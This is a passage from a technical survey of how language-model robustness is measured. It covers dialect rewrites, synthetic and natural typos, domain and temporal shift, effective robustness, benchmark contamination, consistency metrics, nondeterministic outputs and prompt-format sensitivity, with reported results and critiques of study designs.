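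Their other measure is flawed because it compares scores on different sets of questions. GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% on MMLU in standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, but the rules for Chicano English altered only 6,772 of the 11,672 questions. Of the altered questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, it got 4.8% wrong in Chicano English. Its accuracy on the altered questions could therefore have fallen by at most 4.8 points, so part of the 6.1-point gap must come from the choice of questions.

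Pan and colleagues also applied the dialect's rules one at a time. The existential "it", a dropped form of "be", and "y'all" for "you" each accounted for at least 45% of the dialect's effect where they could be used. Some of these sentences may puzzle people who don't speak the dialect. In "Is it a difference between the two?", for example, "it" could mean "there" or refer to something already mentioned. The researchers accept that human readers might also do worse.

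### Dialect in speakers' own words

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents the benchmark ReDial, for which the researchers hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The rewrites had to sound natural and keep every number, condition and technical detail. Other AAVE speakers checked that they sounded natural. People who did not speak the dialect then checked that the essential information had survived. GPT-4o repeated that check, and a person reviewed every problem it flagged.

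A checker who doesn't speak AAVE can confirm that a number is still there, but may miss a change in how the sentence uses it. The rewriters could judge this best, and Lin and colleagues relied on them to preserve the meaning. Having AAVE speakers solve both versions of the problems would have been a stronger check.

| Model, 2024 | Standard English | AAVE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
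| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |

About 80% of GPT-4o's large gap comes from 240 planning problems, on which its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. It lost between 0.3 and 5 points on the other three groups of tasks. When Lin and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, its planning score fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. Asking models to restate the problem in standard English before answering did not close the gap.

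In one programming task, the rewritten prompt began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name. GPT-4o treated this as a general statement and did not use the name. Anyone who knows the construction would read it as an instruction, so this looks like a real failure. Lin and colleagues also attribute some mathematical errors to unclear references to quantities. If an AAVE speaker would also find the reference unclear, the rewriting has made the problem harder.

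The models are now about two years old, so all the gaps may be smaller today. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, write that language models increasingly understand dialectal English but still produce only a standard, mostly American variety. Dialect also causes problems in Japanese. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, found that speech models handled Japanese dialects better when their underlying text models did, and that training on dialect data helped.

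ReDial and Multi-VALUE give opposite results on whether rule-based changes exaggerate how much dialect hurts models. In ReDial, Lin and colleagues found that models lost less performance when rules added AAVE features to the standard problems than when speakers rewrote the problems. Ziems and colleagues had speakers correct the program's output in Multi-VALUE, and models lost less on the corrected versions. The results probably differ because correcting a sentence mostly removes dialect features, while rewriting it freely also adds idioms such as "wrap it up", which no grammatical rule would produce. Free rewriting is closer to how people write, but it also gives speakers more chances to change the problem.

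A third method is to have a language model rewrite the text. *EnDive* (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences from each dialect and had it convert the test questions. This can introduce idioms that rules leave out, but Lin and colleagues warn that the model may have the same biases the test is meant to reveal.

### Can training on synthetic errors prepare a model for natural ones?

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on artificial errors hardly helped their German model handle natural misspellings. The model scored 14.0 on natural misspellings after ordinary training, and 15.6 after training on scrambled words and keyboard errors. After training on natural misspellings it scored 34.6, but its score on clean text fell from 34.8 to 25.8. The comparison favors training on natural misspellings, because the misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same list. A model trained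 on texts with "Trozdem" in place of "Trotzdem" can learn the misspelling as another German word.

Karpukhin and colleagues obtained a different result with different synthetic errors. In training, they left 60% of words clean and divided the rest equally among dropped, added, replaced and swapped letters, with new errors each time the model saw a sentence. On German text with natural misspellings in 39% of words, this training raised the score from 12.5 to 23.3, while the score on clean text fell by only 0.7. Dropped letters helped most, and without them the score was 15.0. Training on replaced letters alone did not help.

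This fits what Belinkov and Bisk found when they examined about 40 natural German errors. About a third were missing letters, and another third came from how words sound. Their synthetic errors included neither kind. The studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Synthetic errors helped when they resembled the natural ones and left enough of the text intact.

The benefit did not extend to Reddit posts, where Karpukhin and colleagues' training changed the scores by half a point in either direction. Such posts contain few misspellings but differ from other text in their slang, new names and shortened words, such as the French "catho" for "catholique". Training on text with randomly dropped letters does little to prepare a model for these. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) imitated features of social media text more directly and recovered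 part of the loss.

For Wikipedia revisions, Wu and colleagues added either naturally revised passages or passages altered by one of thirteen programs to the training data of encoder models. The programs made changes such as swapping letters, replacing words with synonyms or deleting words. Both kinds of passage generally helped, and some synthetic changes helped more than the natural ones. The table shows F1 scores on the smaller challenge set for training with natural revisions.

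| Model | Before: original passages | Before: revised passages | After: original passages | After: revised passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 76.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 | 78.5 | 91.8 | 81.5 |

Several differences could explain why synthetic training helped here and not in Belinkov and Bisk's experiment. Wu and colleagues' models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, while Belinkov and Bisk trained theirs on at most 235,000 sentences. Translating a text also requires nearly every word, while answering a reading question may depend on one sentence. Wikipedia revisions are mostly correct English, so a model doesn't have to learn particular misspellings and may only need to learn not to rely on one exact wording.

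The way Wu and colleagues selected the questions may also explain part of the gain. The challenge set consists of questions that encoder models answered correctly with one passage and wrongly with the other. Some of those results will have been accidents of a particular training run, so any newly trained model would tend to do somewhat worse on the "original" passages and better on the "revised" ones, as DistilBERT and DeBERTa did. A second model trained only on the ordinary data would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

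### Can a synthetic test replace a natural one?

A synthetic change that is useful in training may still be a poor substitute in a test, where it has to do about as much harm as the natural change. Zhao and colleagues checked this for typing errors by giving Gemma 3 4B the same questions with three kinds of error: random ones, MulTypo's, and word pairs from Wikipedia's edit history. These are its scores in mathematics:

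| Errors per ten words | Random errors | MulTypo | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 7 | 12.0 | 38.8 | 16.4 |

MulTypo closely matches the Wikipedia edits at one error per ten words, but it is far too mild at seven per ten. In Zhao and colleagues' complete results, which cover five tasks at three error rates, the model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 comparisons. This doesn't support their statement that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two.

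The Wikipedia edits are also an imperfect standard because, as Zhao and colleagues note, some replace a word with one that has a different meaning. If such an edit changes a quantity or a relation in a mathematics problem, the old answer may be wrong, and the natural test will then exaggerate the model's weakness. MulTypo avoids some of these errors by leaving numbers unchanged.

The comparison also covers only one model, so it can't show whether the models that do best on synthetic errors also do best on natural ones. A developer choosing between models needs to know this. For images, Taori and colleagues found at best a weak link between the two.

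## New domains, new times and newly collected test sets

A tester can also compare a model's accuracy on two separate collections of text, such as questions about Wikipedia articles and questions about product reviews. The second collection contains no edited versions of texts from the first, so no labels carry over and annotators answer every new question themselves. But the comparison still assumes that the same rule links texts to labels in both collections.

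The tester wants covariate shift, where p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. If p(y|x) also changes, a model can lose accuracy even if it perfectly applies the rule it learned.

### When the labelling rule changes

New annotators may follow a different labelling rule. Suppose the sentiment labels in one dataset come from star ratings, and a customer gives four stars to a kettle with the comment "Arrived Tuesday, boils water." The review is labelled "positive", but annotators who see only the text might well choose "neutral". A model that learned from the star ratings to label such reviews "positive" would then be marked wrong on the annotators' test set.

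This can happen in published benchmarks. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled a benchmark called BOSS from 20 datasets, all but one of which already existed. In one task, a model learns to sort the names in Wikipedia sentences into eight broad types and is then tested on legal documents. BOSS's version of the legal dataset labels all legal entities "miscellaneous", so if a court counts as a legal entity, a model that calls it an organization is marked wrong. The F1 score fell from 79.9 on Wikipedia to 48.0 on the legal texts, but the scores don't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar language and how much from the different categories.

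Time can also change the answer to an unchanged question. At the start of July 2024, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" was Rishi Sunak, and by the end of the month it was Keir Starmer. A model that still gives the old answer has outdated information but has not misread the question, so training it on more varied wording would not help.

A tester can avoid the problem by adding the date to the question, or by supplying a passage and asking about its contents. With a passage, the answer stays the same whatever happens later, which makes reading comprehension convenient for studying shifts.

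### Four new test sets for SQuAD

Many early studies of domain shift trained a model on one existing dataset and tested it on another. Such datasets usually differ in more than their subject. Human F1 scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, differ by 10 points, so a model's drop in F1 between the two can't all be due to the change in subject.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, changed only the source of the passages. They repeated SQuAD's procedure on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the lengths of the original passages and gave crowdworkers nearly the same task, with the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. They ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on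 the new test sets.

| Source of the passages | Questions | Average drop, all models | Drop, BERT | Drop, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 7,938 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The drops are in F1 points from the original SQuAD. The new Wikipedia set is a control. If A is a model's average score, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they come from, the drop has three parts:

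$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first part of the drop comes from developers tuning their models to the old test over several years, the second from the new source, and the third from chance in the choice of new questions. The second part should be close to zero for new Wikipedia articles, so the small drop there means that the first part was small too. The much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon must therefore come mainly from the change of source.

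The models' lower scores could still reflect bad questions. Reviews might be vaguer than encyclopedia articles, or the crowdworkers might have made more mistakes with them. The human scores make this unlikely. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 of SQuAD's training questions and checking their answers. The practice matters because F1 penalizes answers that are longer or shorter than expected, and the models had learned SQuAD's answer conventions from its training data.

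People scored 95.1 on the original questions and 92.1 on the questions about Amazon reviews. Their score fell nearly as much on the new Wikipedia set, so the switch to reviews seems to have had almost no effect on them. XLNet, the best model on the leaderboard, matched people on the original questions but scored only 81.7 on the Amazon set. If faulty answers had caused that drop, people's scores should have fallen more as well.

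Miller and colleagues could not explain why models did so much worse on Amazon reviews. In samples of 192 questions, 18.8% of the Amazon questions required general knowledge to connect the question's wording to the passage's, compared with 8.3% of the SQuAD questions. But differences in the reasoning required explained almost none of the drop in performance, and differences in answer type and sentence structure explained little.

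### Shifts built from existing datasets

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) used seven existing datasets, each either split by source or topic or paired with a similar dataset. They compared older networks with BERT and its relatives, which were first trained on large amounts of general text. The table compares an LSTM, one of the older networks, with RoBERTa, one of BERT's relatives. The first two rows give accuracy, and the others give 100 times the correlation with human ratings of how similar two sentences are.

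| Training data → test data | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Short expert film reviews → long amateur ones | 87.5 → 78.0 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Long amateur film reviews → short expert ones | 89.9 → 63.7 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Photo captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → other sentences from the news | 66.2 → −1.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

The first number in each row is the score on new examples from the training source. RoBERTa's score fell far less than the LSTM's in all four cases. Larger versions of BERT were not more robust than smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa benefited from training on more varied general text.

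Their results on news also show how misleading a simple drop can be. BERT trained on questions about CNN articles scored 53.2 on CNN and 46.7 on the Daily Mail, a loss of 6.5 points. BERT trained on the Daily Mail scored 48.2 there and 51.8 on CNN, a gain of 3.6, so the Daily Mail questions are evidently harder. Comparing the two models on the same questions removes this difference. Training on the other source lowered the score by 1.4 points on CNN (from 53.2 to 51.8) and by 1.5 on the Daily Mail (from 48.2 to 46.7). Most of the 6.5-point loss was therefore due to a difference between the tests.

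The drops in BOSS are large partly by design. Yuan and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks were too easy, so they looked for datasets that differed from the training data and caused severe drops. For sentiment, they trained T5-large on Amazon reviews, where it scored 90.9%, and tested it on six other datasets. It averaged 92.5% on the three they left out of BOSS and 57.5% on the three they kept. Two of the omitted datasets have only two labels instead of three, which makes them easier. Even so, developers can't use the average drop in BOSS to predict how a model will do on a typical new source, though BOSS can show that severe shifts exist.

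Six of its fifteen shifted datasets are also not natural in the sense used here. Four contain examples that people or programs designed to fool models, and GPT-3 wrote the examples in the other two.

Yuan and colleagues then compared T5-large with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general chat model that received only instructions:

| Model | Amazon reviews | DynaSent (written to fool models) | Tweets | Expert film reviews |
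|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained on Amazon reviews | 90.9% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.6% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 77.0% |

They conclude that small specialized models do better on familiar data and large general ones on unfamiliar data. However, the comparison favors GPT-3.5 Turbo, because they chose the datasets partly based on where T5-large failed. The pattern also had exceptions. On questions about CNN articles, for example, a version of T5 trained on SQuAD scored 63.8, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47.7.

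### Effective robustness

A model that is better on familiar data is usually better on unfamiliar data too. Among the SQuAD models, the original score predicted the score on each new source well. A high score on Amazon reviews may therefore mean only that a model is good at answering questions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori and colleagues, introduced effective robustness to separate the two. It is the accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy one would predict from the original data:

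$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on the original and shifted data. The function β gives the prediction. Researchers fit it as a line to the results of many ordinary models. The line usually fits best on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with its log odds, log(a/(1 − a)).

Suppose that, for ordinary models, moving from film reviews to tweets halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy on film reviews has odds of 4 to 1. Halving them gives 2 to 1, so its predicted accuracy on tweets is 66.7%. A model with 90% accuracy on film reviews has odds of 9 to 1, which halve to 4.5 to 1, so its predicted accuracy on tweets is 81.8%.

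| | Film reviews | Tweets, predicted | Tweets, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model I | 80% | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
| Model J | 90% | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 points |

The actual accuracies come from Taori and colleagues' example. Model I is more robust by this measure, but Model J still classifies slightly more tweets correctly, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to sort tweets. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general.

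A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on both datasets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes accuracy on the shifted data. On neighboring video frames, image models trained to resist small attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the attack-resistant versions of one common network were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version.

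In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied effective robustness to text by testing more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. Among models trained on all of SQuAD, the SQuAD score largely determined the average score on the other datasets, whatever the model's design. Models given only the question, or a few examples in the prompt, did better on the other datasets than expected from their SQuAD scores. The best model given prompt examples did about as well on those datasets as the best model trained on all of SQuAD, though it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD.

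This advantage shrank with training. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD training examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) had similarly reported that models pre-trained on larger datasets showed effective robustness partway through further training and lost it by the end.

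Part of the advantage may come from the choice of SQuAD as the reference. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard labeled collection, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, using a newer version of the ImageNet test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the results were predicted from accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the results were predicted from accuracy on YFCC.

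This happens because a model does relatively badly on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, so the prediction for the shifted test is low and easy to beat. Suppose a chat model that never trained on labeled film reviews scores 70% on them and 65% on tweets. The line above predicts 53.8% for tweets, which gives the model an effective robustness of about +11 points. But the model never had the advantage on film reviews that a specialist trained on them would lose when tested on tweets.

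Shi and colleagues solve this problem by predicting from two reference tests at once, one for each group's training data. In another comparison, using both tests reduced the ImageNet models' apparent advantage from 3.9 points to 0.6. Researchers can use this method only if they know what each model was trained on.

### Does robustness to synthetic changes carry over?

In their main experiment, Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included blur, artificial snow and deliberate attacks. The natural conditions used unmodified pictures from a new collection or from neighboring video frames. People had thoroughly checked the labels for most of the natural test sets.

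Effective robustness on synthetic tests did not reliably carry over to natural shifts, so these tests are a poor substitute. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation with robustness on a newly collected ImageNet test was 0.24 for synthetic image damage and −0.05 for attacks. Most methods that helped with synthetic changes did little for newly collected pictures. Training on much more varied data helped more often, but in the best case it only reduced the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet test from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model, trained on 300 million images, gained nothing.

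The exception was neighboring video frames, where training against attacks did raise effective robustness. These frames differ by small changes across the picture, much as an attacked image differs from its original. Similarly, synthetic typing errors helped most when they resembled real ones.

For text, the closest evidence comes from training methods. Awadalla and colleagues tested two methods that train a model to withstand small artificial disturbances, and neither noticeably improved effective robustness on the other 15 datasets. In BOSS, one of these methods, FreeLB, brought small gains on more than half of the datasets. Another method, EDA, adds copies of the training texts with words randomly replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted. On the inference task, it lowered accuracy on MNLI itself from 89.4% to 65.6%. A possible cause is that the altered copies keep their original labels,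 which can be wrong if, for example, "not" is deleted from one sentence.

Some synthetic training didn't help with natural shifts in these experiments, but the experiments don't show whether the language models that do best on tests with typos or paraphrases also do best on new domains. Finding out would require testing many models on both kinds of test and comparing their effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues did for images.

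### Recent results

Large shifts still occur in what people ask chatbots. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on requests from some months, groups of users or regions, and tested them on requests from others. They measured similarity with MAUVE, on which lower values mean a greater difference. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later requests and 0.05 between regions.

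For each shifted set of requests, they also trained a second model on requests from the same months, group or region. GPT-4o judged which model's replies were better, and the first model lost an average of 73% of the comparisons. They report this as a "73% average loss", but it doesn't measure a fall in accuracy. The first model could lose that often even if its replies were only slightly worse each time.

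Two equally good models would also often lose to each other. In one example, a model trained on the first months lost 53% of comparisons on requests from a later month and tied 15%. Equally good models with the same number of ties would each lose about 42%, which is 11 points less. The average loss rate between groups of users was much higher, at 88%.

Both models answer the same requests, so harder requests can't explain the result. But the training replies came from various OpenAI models. If the mix differed between months or groups, the second model may have learned from a better teacher or a different style, and the labelling rule would have changed along with the requests. The trained models are also small and about two years old, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

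Programs that detect AI-written text also perform worse on new domains. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector on nine of the ten domains in the MAGE collection, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each domain. The detector performed well below its usual level every time. The label records whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so differences between annotators can't explain the drop.

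The detector's confidence scores gave almost no sign that it might be wrong. For 99.4% of 10,000 texts from the held-out domains, it put the probability of machine authorship at or below 5% or at or above 95%, so a user who checked only the uncertain cases by hand would have checked almost no texts.

Success on one new domain may not extend to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2 and OPT models on several shifted datasets at different points in training. They removed the part of each score that performance on familiar data could predict. The remainders on two shifted datasets could be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the model. A claim that a model is "robust to distribution shift" therefore requires testing on more than one shifted dataset.

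### When the training data are most of the web

All these measurements require some knowledge of what the model was trained on. For a model trained only on SQuAD, Amazon reviews are clearly new. A current chat model was probably trained on many product reviews, newspaper articles and Reddit posts, and its developer may not disclose which ones. Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could not tell which of their datasets were new to large language models.

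Researchers often use such benchmarks anyway. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two benchmarks are out-of-distribution for the models it tests. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), still lists BOSS as a benchmark for how well large language models handle data unlike their training data.

A model may also have seen the test questions and their answers. Suppose it saw 30% of an old benchmark in training and gets 98% of those questions right, but only 80% of the others. Its score is

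$$0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.854$$

A model that has seen a benchmark in training might score more than 85% on it but only 80% on a new benchmark of the same kind and difficulty. The drop would look like fragility, though the only change is that the model can no longer rely on memory. If the model had seen the new benchmark instead of the old one, memorization would raise its new score and hide a real weakness. Miller and colleagues' four test sets have been online since 2020, so a current model may have already seen them.

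*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, covers many models and assumes little about how developers built them. It calls distribution shift important but tests perturbations instead, because measuring distribution shift requires test data sorted by domain or population, as well as information about the training data. The benchmark makes mild changes to each text, such as common misspellings and different capitalization, and counts a model's worst result across the versions of that text.

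They restrict these changes to tasks such as classification and question answering, because it is hard to specify how the correct answer should change when a model writes a long text. For BoolQ and film reviews, they also use contrast sets, keeping only the edits that change the answer.

HELM's choice replaces one assumption with another. A tester who collects and labels new texts has to know what the model has already seen in order to call the result an effect of shift. Altering texts instead removes that requirement, but the tester then has to assume that the original labels are still correct.

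Some useful measurements don't depend on whether the test texts count as a shift from the training data. A hospital that wants a model to sort its letters can label a few hundred of them and measure the model's accuracy. If the test data record who wrote each text, a tester can compare accuracy between groups, as HELM does where possible. Researchers who train a model further on data they chose, as Seegmiller and Preum did, know at least that part of its training data. A few developers also publish their general training data, as OLMo 2's developers did.

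For other models, the safest source of unseen text is writing from after their training ended. Yuan and colleagues call the passage of time the only confirmed shift for large language models. A later date guarantees that the exact text is new, but an article from last week may still repeat facts that have been online for years.

A lower score on newer text may also just mean that the newer questions are harder. A tester can check this with two models whose training ended at different times. Suppose Model K's training ended in June 2025 and Model L's in January 2026, and the tester uses the same procedure to write questions about articles from spring and autumn 2025. If Model K falls from 90% to 80% and Model L from 91% to 88%, harder questions could account for about 3 points of Model K's loss. The other 7 points are better evidence that Model K has trouble with new material. The tester also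 has to turn off web search so that Model K can't look up the autumn articles.

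## How stability is scored, and how stable recent models are

Recent studies disagree about how much harmless changes to test texts affect language models. Estimates range from almost no effect to a loss of more than 20 points of accuracy. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies score stability, because different scoring methods can give very different results for the same answers. The table shows a model's answers to four invented multiple-choice questions, each in four versions.

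| Question | Correct answer | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks added | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | D | B | D |
| 4 | D | A | B | A | C |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Let A₀ be the accuracy on the originals and A₁ to A_k the accuracies on the k altered versions of the test. Then

$$\text{mean drop}=A_0-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}A_j \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case drop}=A_0-\min_{j}A_j$$

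In the example, the mean drop is 16.7 points and the worst-case drop is 25.

A tester can also score each question by its worst version, as HELM does, so that a question counts as correct only if the model gets every version right. This usually gives a lower score. Suppose each of ten alterations makes a model fail two of 100 questions, but a different two each time. Any one alteration lowers accuracy by 2 points, but the model fails 20 questions in at least one version.

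Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, use strict consistency, the share of questions that get the same answer in every version:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_{i0})=f(x_{i1})=\dots=f(x_{ik})\big]$$

Here x_ij is version j of question i, and the bracket equals 1 if all the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. In the example, only questions 1 and 2 have matching answers across all versions, so the score is 50%. The model was wrong on every version of question 4, but it gave three different wrong answers. If the tester compared only whether each answer was right or wrong, question 4 would count as consistent and the score would be 75%.

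Adding versions can lower strict consistency but never raise it, so a score over 24 versions isn't comparable with a score over five. For example, Alkaeed and colleagues would have found a smaller share of medical questions unstable with three rewordings per question than with nine.

### Accurate models look more consistent

Strict consistency also depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of answering any version of any question correctly, and that its success on one version has no bearing on the others. Its chance of getting all 24 versions of a question right is

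$$0.96^{24}\approx 0.38$$

| Accuracy | Right on 2 of 2 versions | Right on 12 of 12 | Right on 24 of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 28% | 8% |
| 96% | 92% | 61% | 38% |
| 99% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

If a new model is 96% accurate and its predecessor was 90% accurate, strict consistency over 24 versions could rise from 8% to 38% just because the new model makes fewer mistakes, even if it is no better at ignoring wording.

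Some questions are hard in any wording, so real mistakes are not independent. At the opposite extreme from independence, a 96% accurate model might miss the same 4% of questions in every version and always get the rest right. A score well above 38% therefore shows that a model's mistakes cluster on certain questions, as expected.

### The same input, run twice

A model may also change its answer even when the input stays the same. Language models choose each token from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely one. At temperature zero they should always pick the most likely token. But providers process many users' requests together, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that the size of the batch and the order of the calculations can change how numbers are rounded. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse the choice,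 and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that one reversal can change the rest of the response. It cites earlier work that found accuracy varied by a few points between runs, most of all for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) measured the spread in accuracy over 20 identical runs with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by running them three times on identical tasks, then repeated the test with cosmetic changes to the screen.

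| Agent's model | Average success, identical runs | Success in all three identical runs | Average success, cosmetic changes | Success in all three, cosmetic changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 56.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Kimi | 50.8% | 35.7% | 51.6% | 35.5% |

GPT-5 solved far fewer tasks three times out of three than once, even when nothing changed. Cosmetic changes lowered the stricter score by only another 3.8 points. A tester who had only the last two columns might attribute GPT-5's unreliability to these small visual changes. Only the Claude model's decline was statistically significant.

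Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of noise in test scores: variation between repeated runs and the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant, if the tester treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several runs reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Robustness tests already compare versions of the same question, so the main thing they usually lack is repeated runs.

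Stability can also be measured from repeated runs alone. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, calculate the success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds or fails all five times, but only 0.04 if it succeeds three times. As with Model B, an agent can get the maximum score by always failing.

### When the answer is free text

A program can check whether two multiple-choice answers are the same. Scoring free-text answers requires someone to judge whether they mean the same thing, which is also the problem with altered test texts. "Khartoum", "Khartoum, Sudan" and "The rivers meet at Khartoum" are three different strings, but a person would hardly call a model inconsistent for giving all of them.

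Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, give an example in which the rewording and the answer are both doubtful. The original question was at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the correct answer is Khartoum. A model reworded "city" as "geographical location", and Llama 3.1 then answered "Sudan's confluence", which they count as a failure. The answer is vague, but the rewording removed the requirement to name a city.

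Strict consistency can also depend on which answers the judge compares. A lenient judge might match "Khartoum" with "Khartoum, Sudan", and "Khartoum, Sudan" with "Sudan", although "Khartoum" and "Sudan" are different answers. Because 24 versions make 276 pairs, testers usually compare each answer with the gold label instead of with every other answer. This is simpler but misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

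### Large swings from format alone

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported that models' accuracy could vary widely with the format of a prompt. Their method, FormatSpread, changes only formatting details such as separators, capitals and spacing, and measures the resulting spread in performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this and later work. In one study it describes, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. In another, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models scored higher.

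Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring method caused the measured instability. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options and takes the most probable option as its answer. The model never writes an answer, so a template that makes it likely to begin its reply with something other than a listed option can distort the comparison.

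With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Hua and colleagues then let the models write their answers and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether each matched the correct one. Gemma-2's standard deviation fell to 0.5 percentage points.

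The rankings of four open models also became steadier. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings under different templates, where 1 means the order never changed.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA, the ranking still depended a good deal on the template. On MATH, a program that recognized equivalent formulas gave almost the same correlation as the judge (both about 0.96). The improvement therefore requires only a scoring method that recognizes a correct answer in another form, which doesn't have to be a language model.

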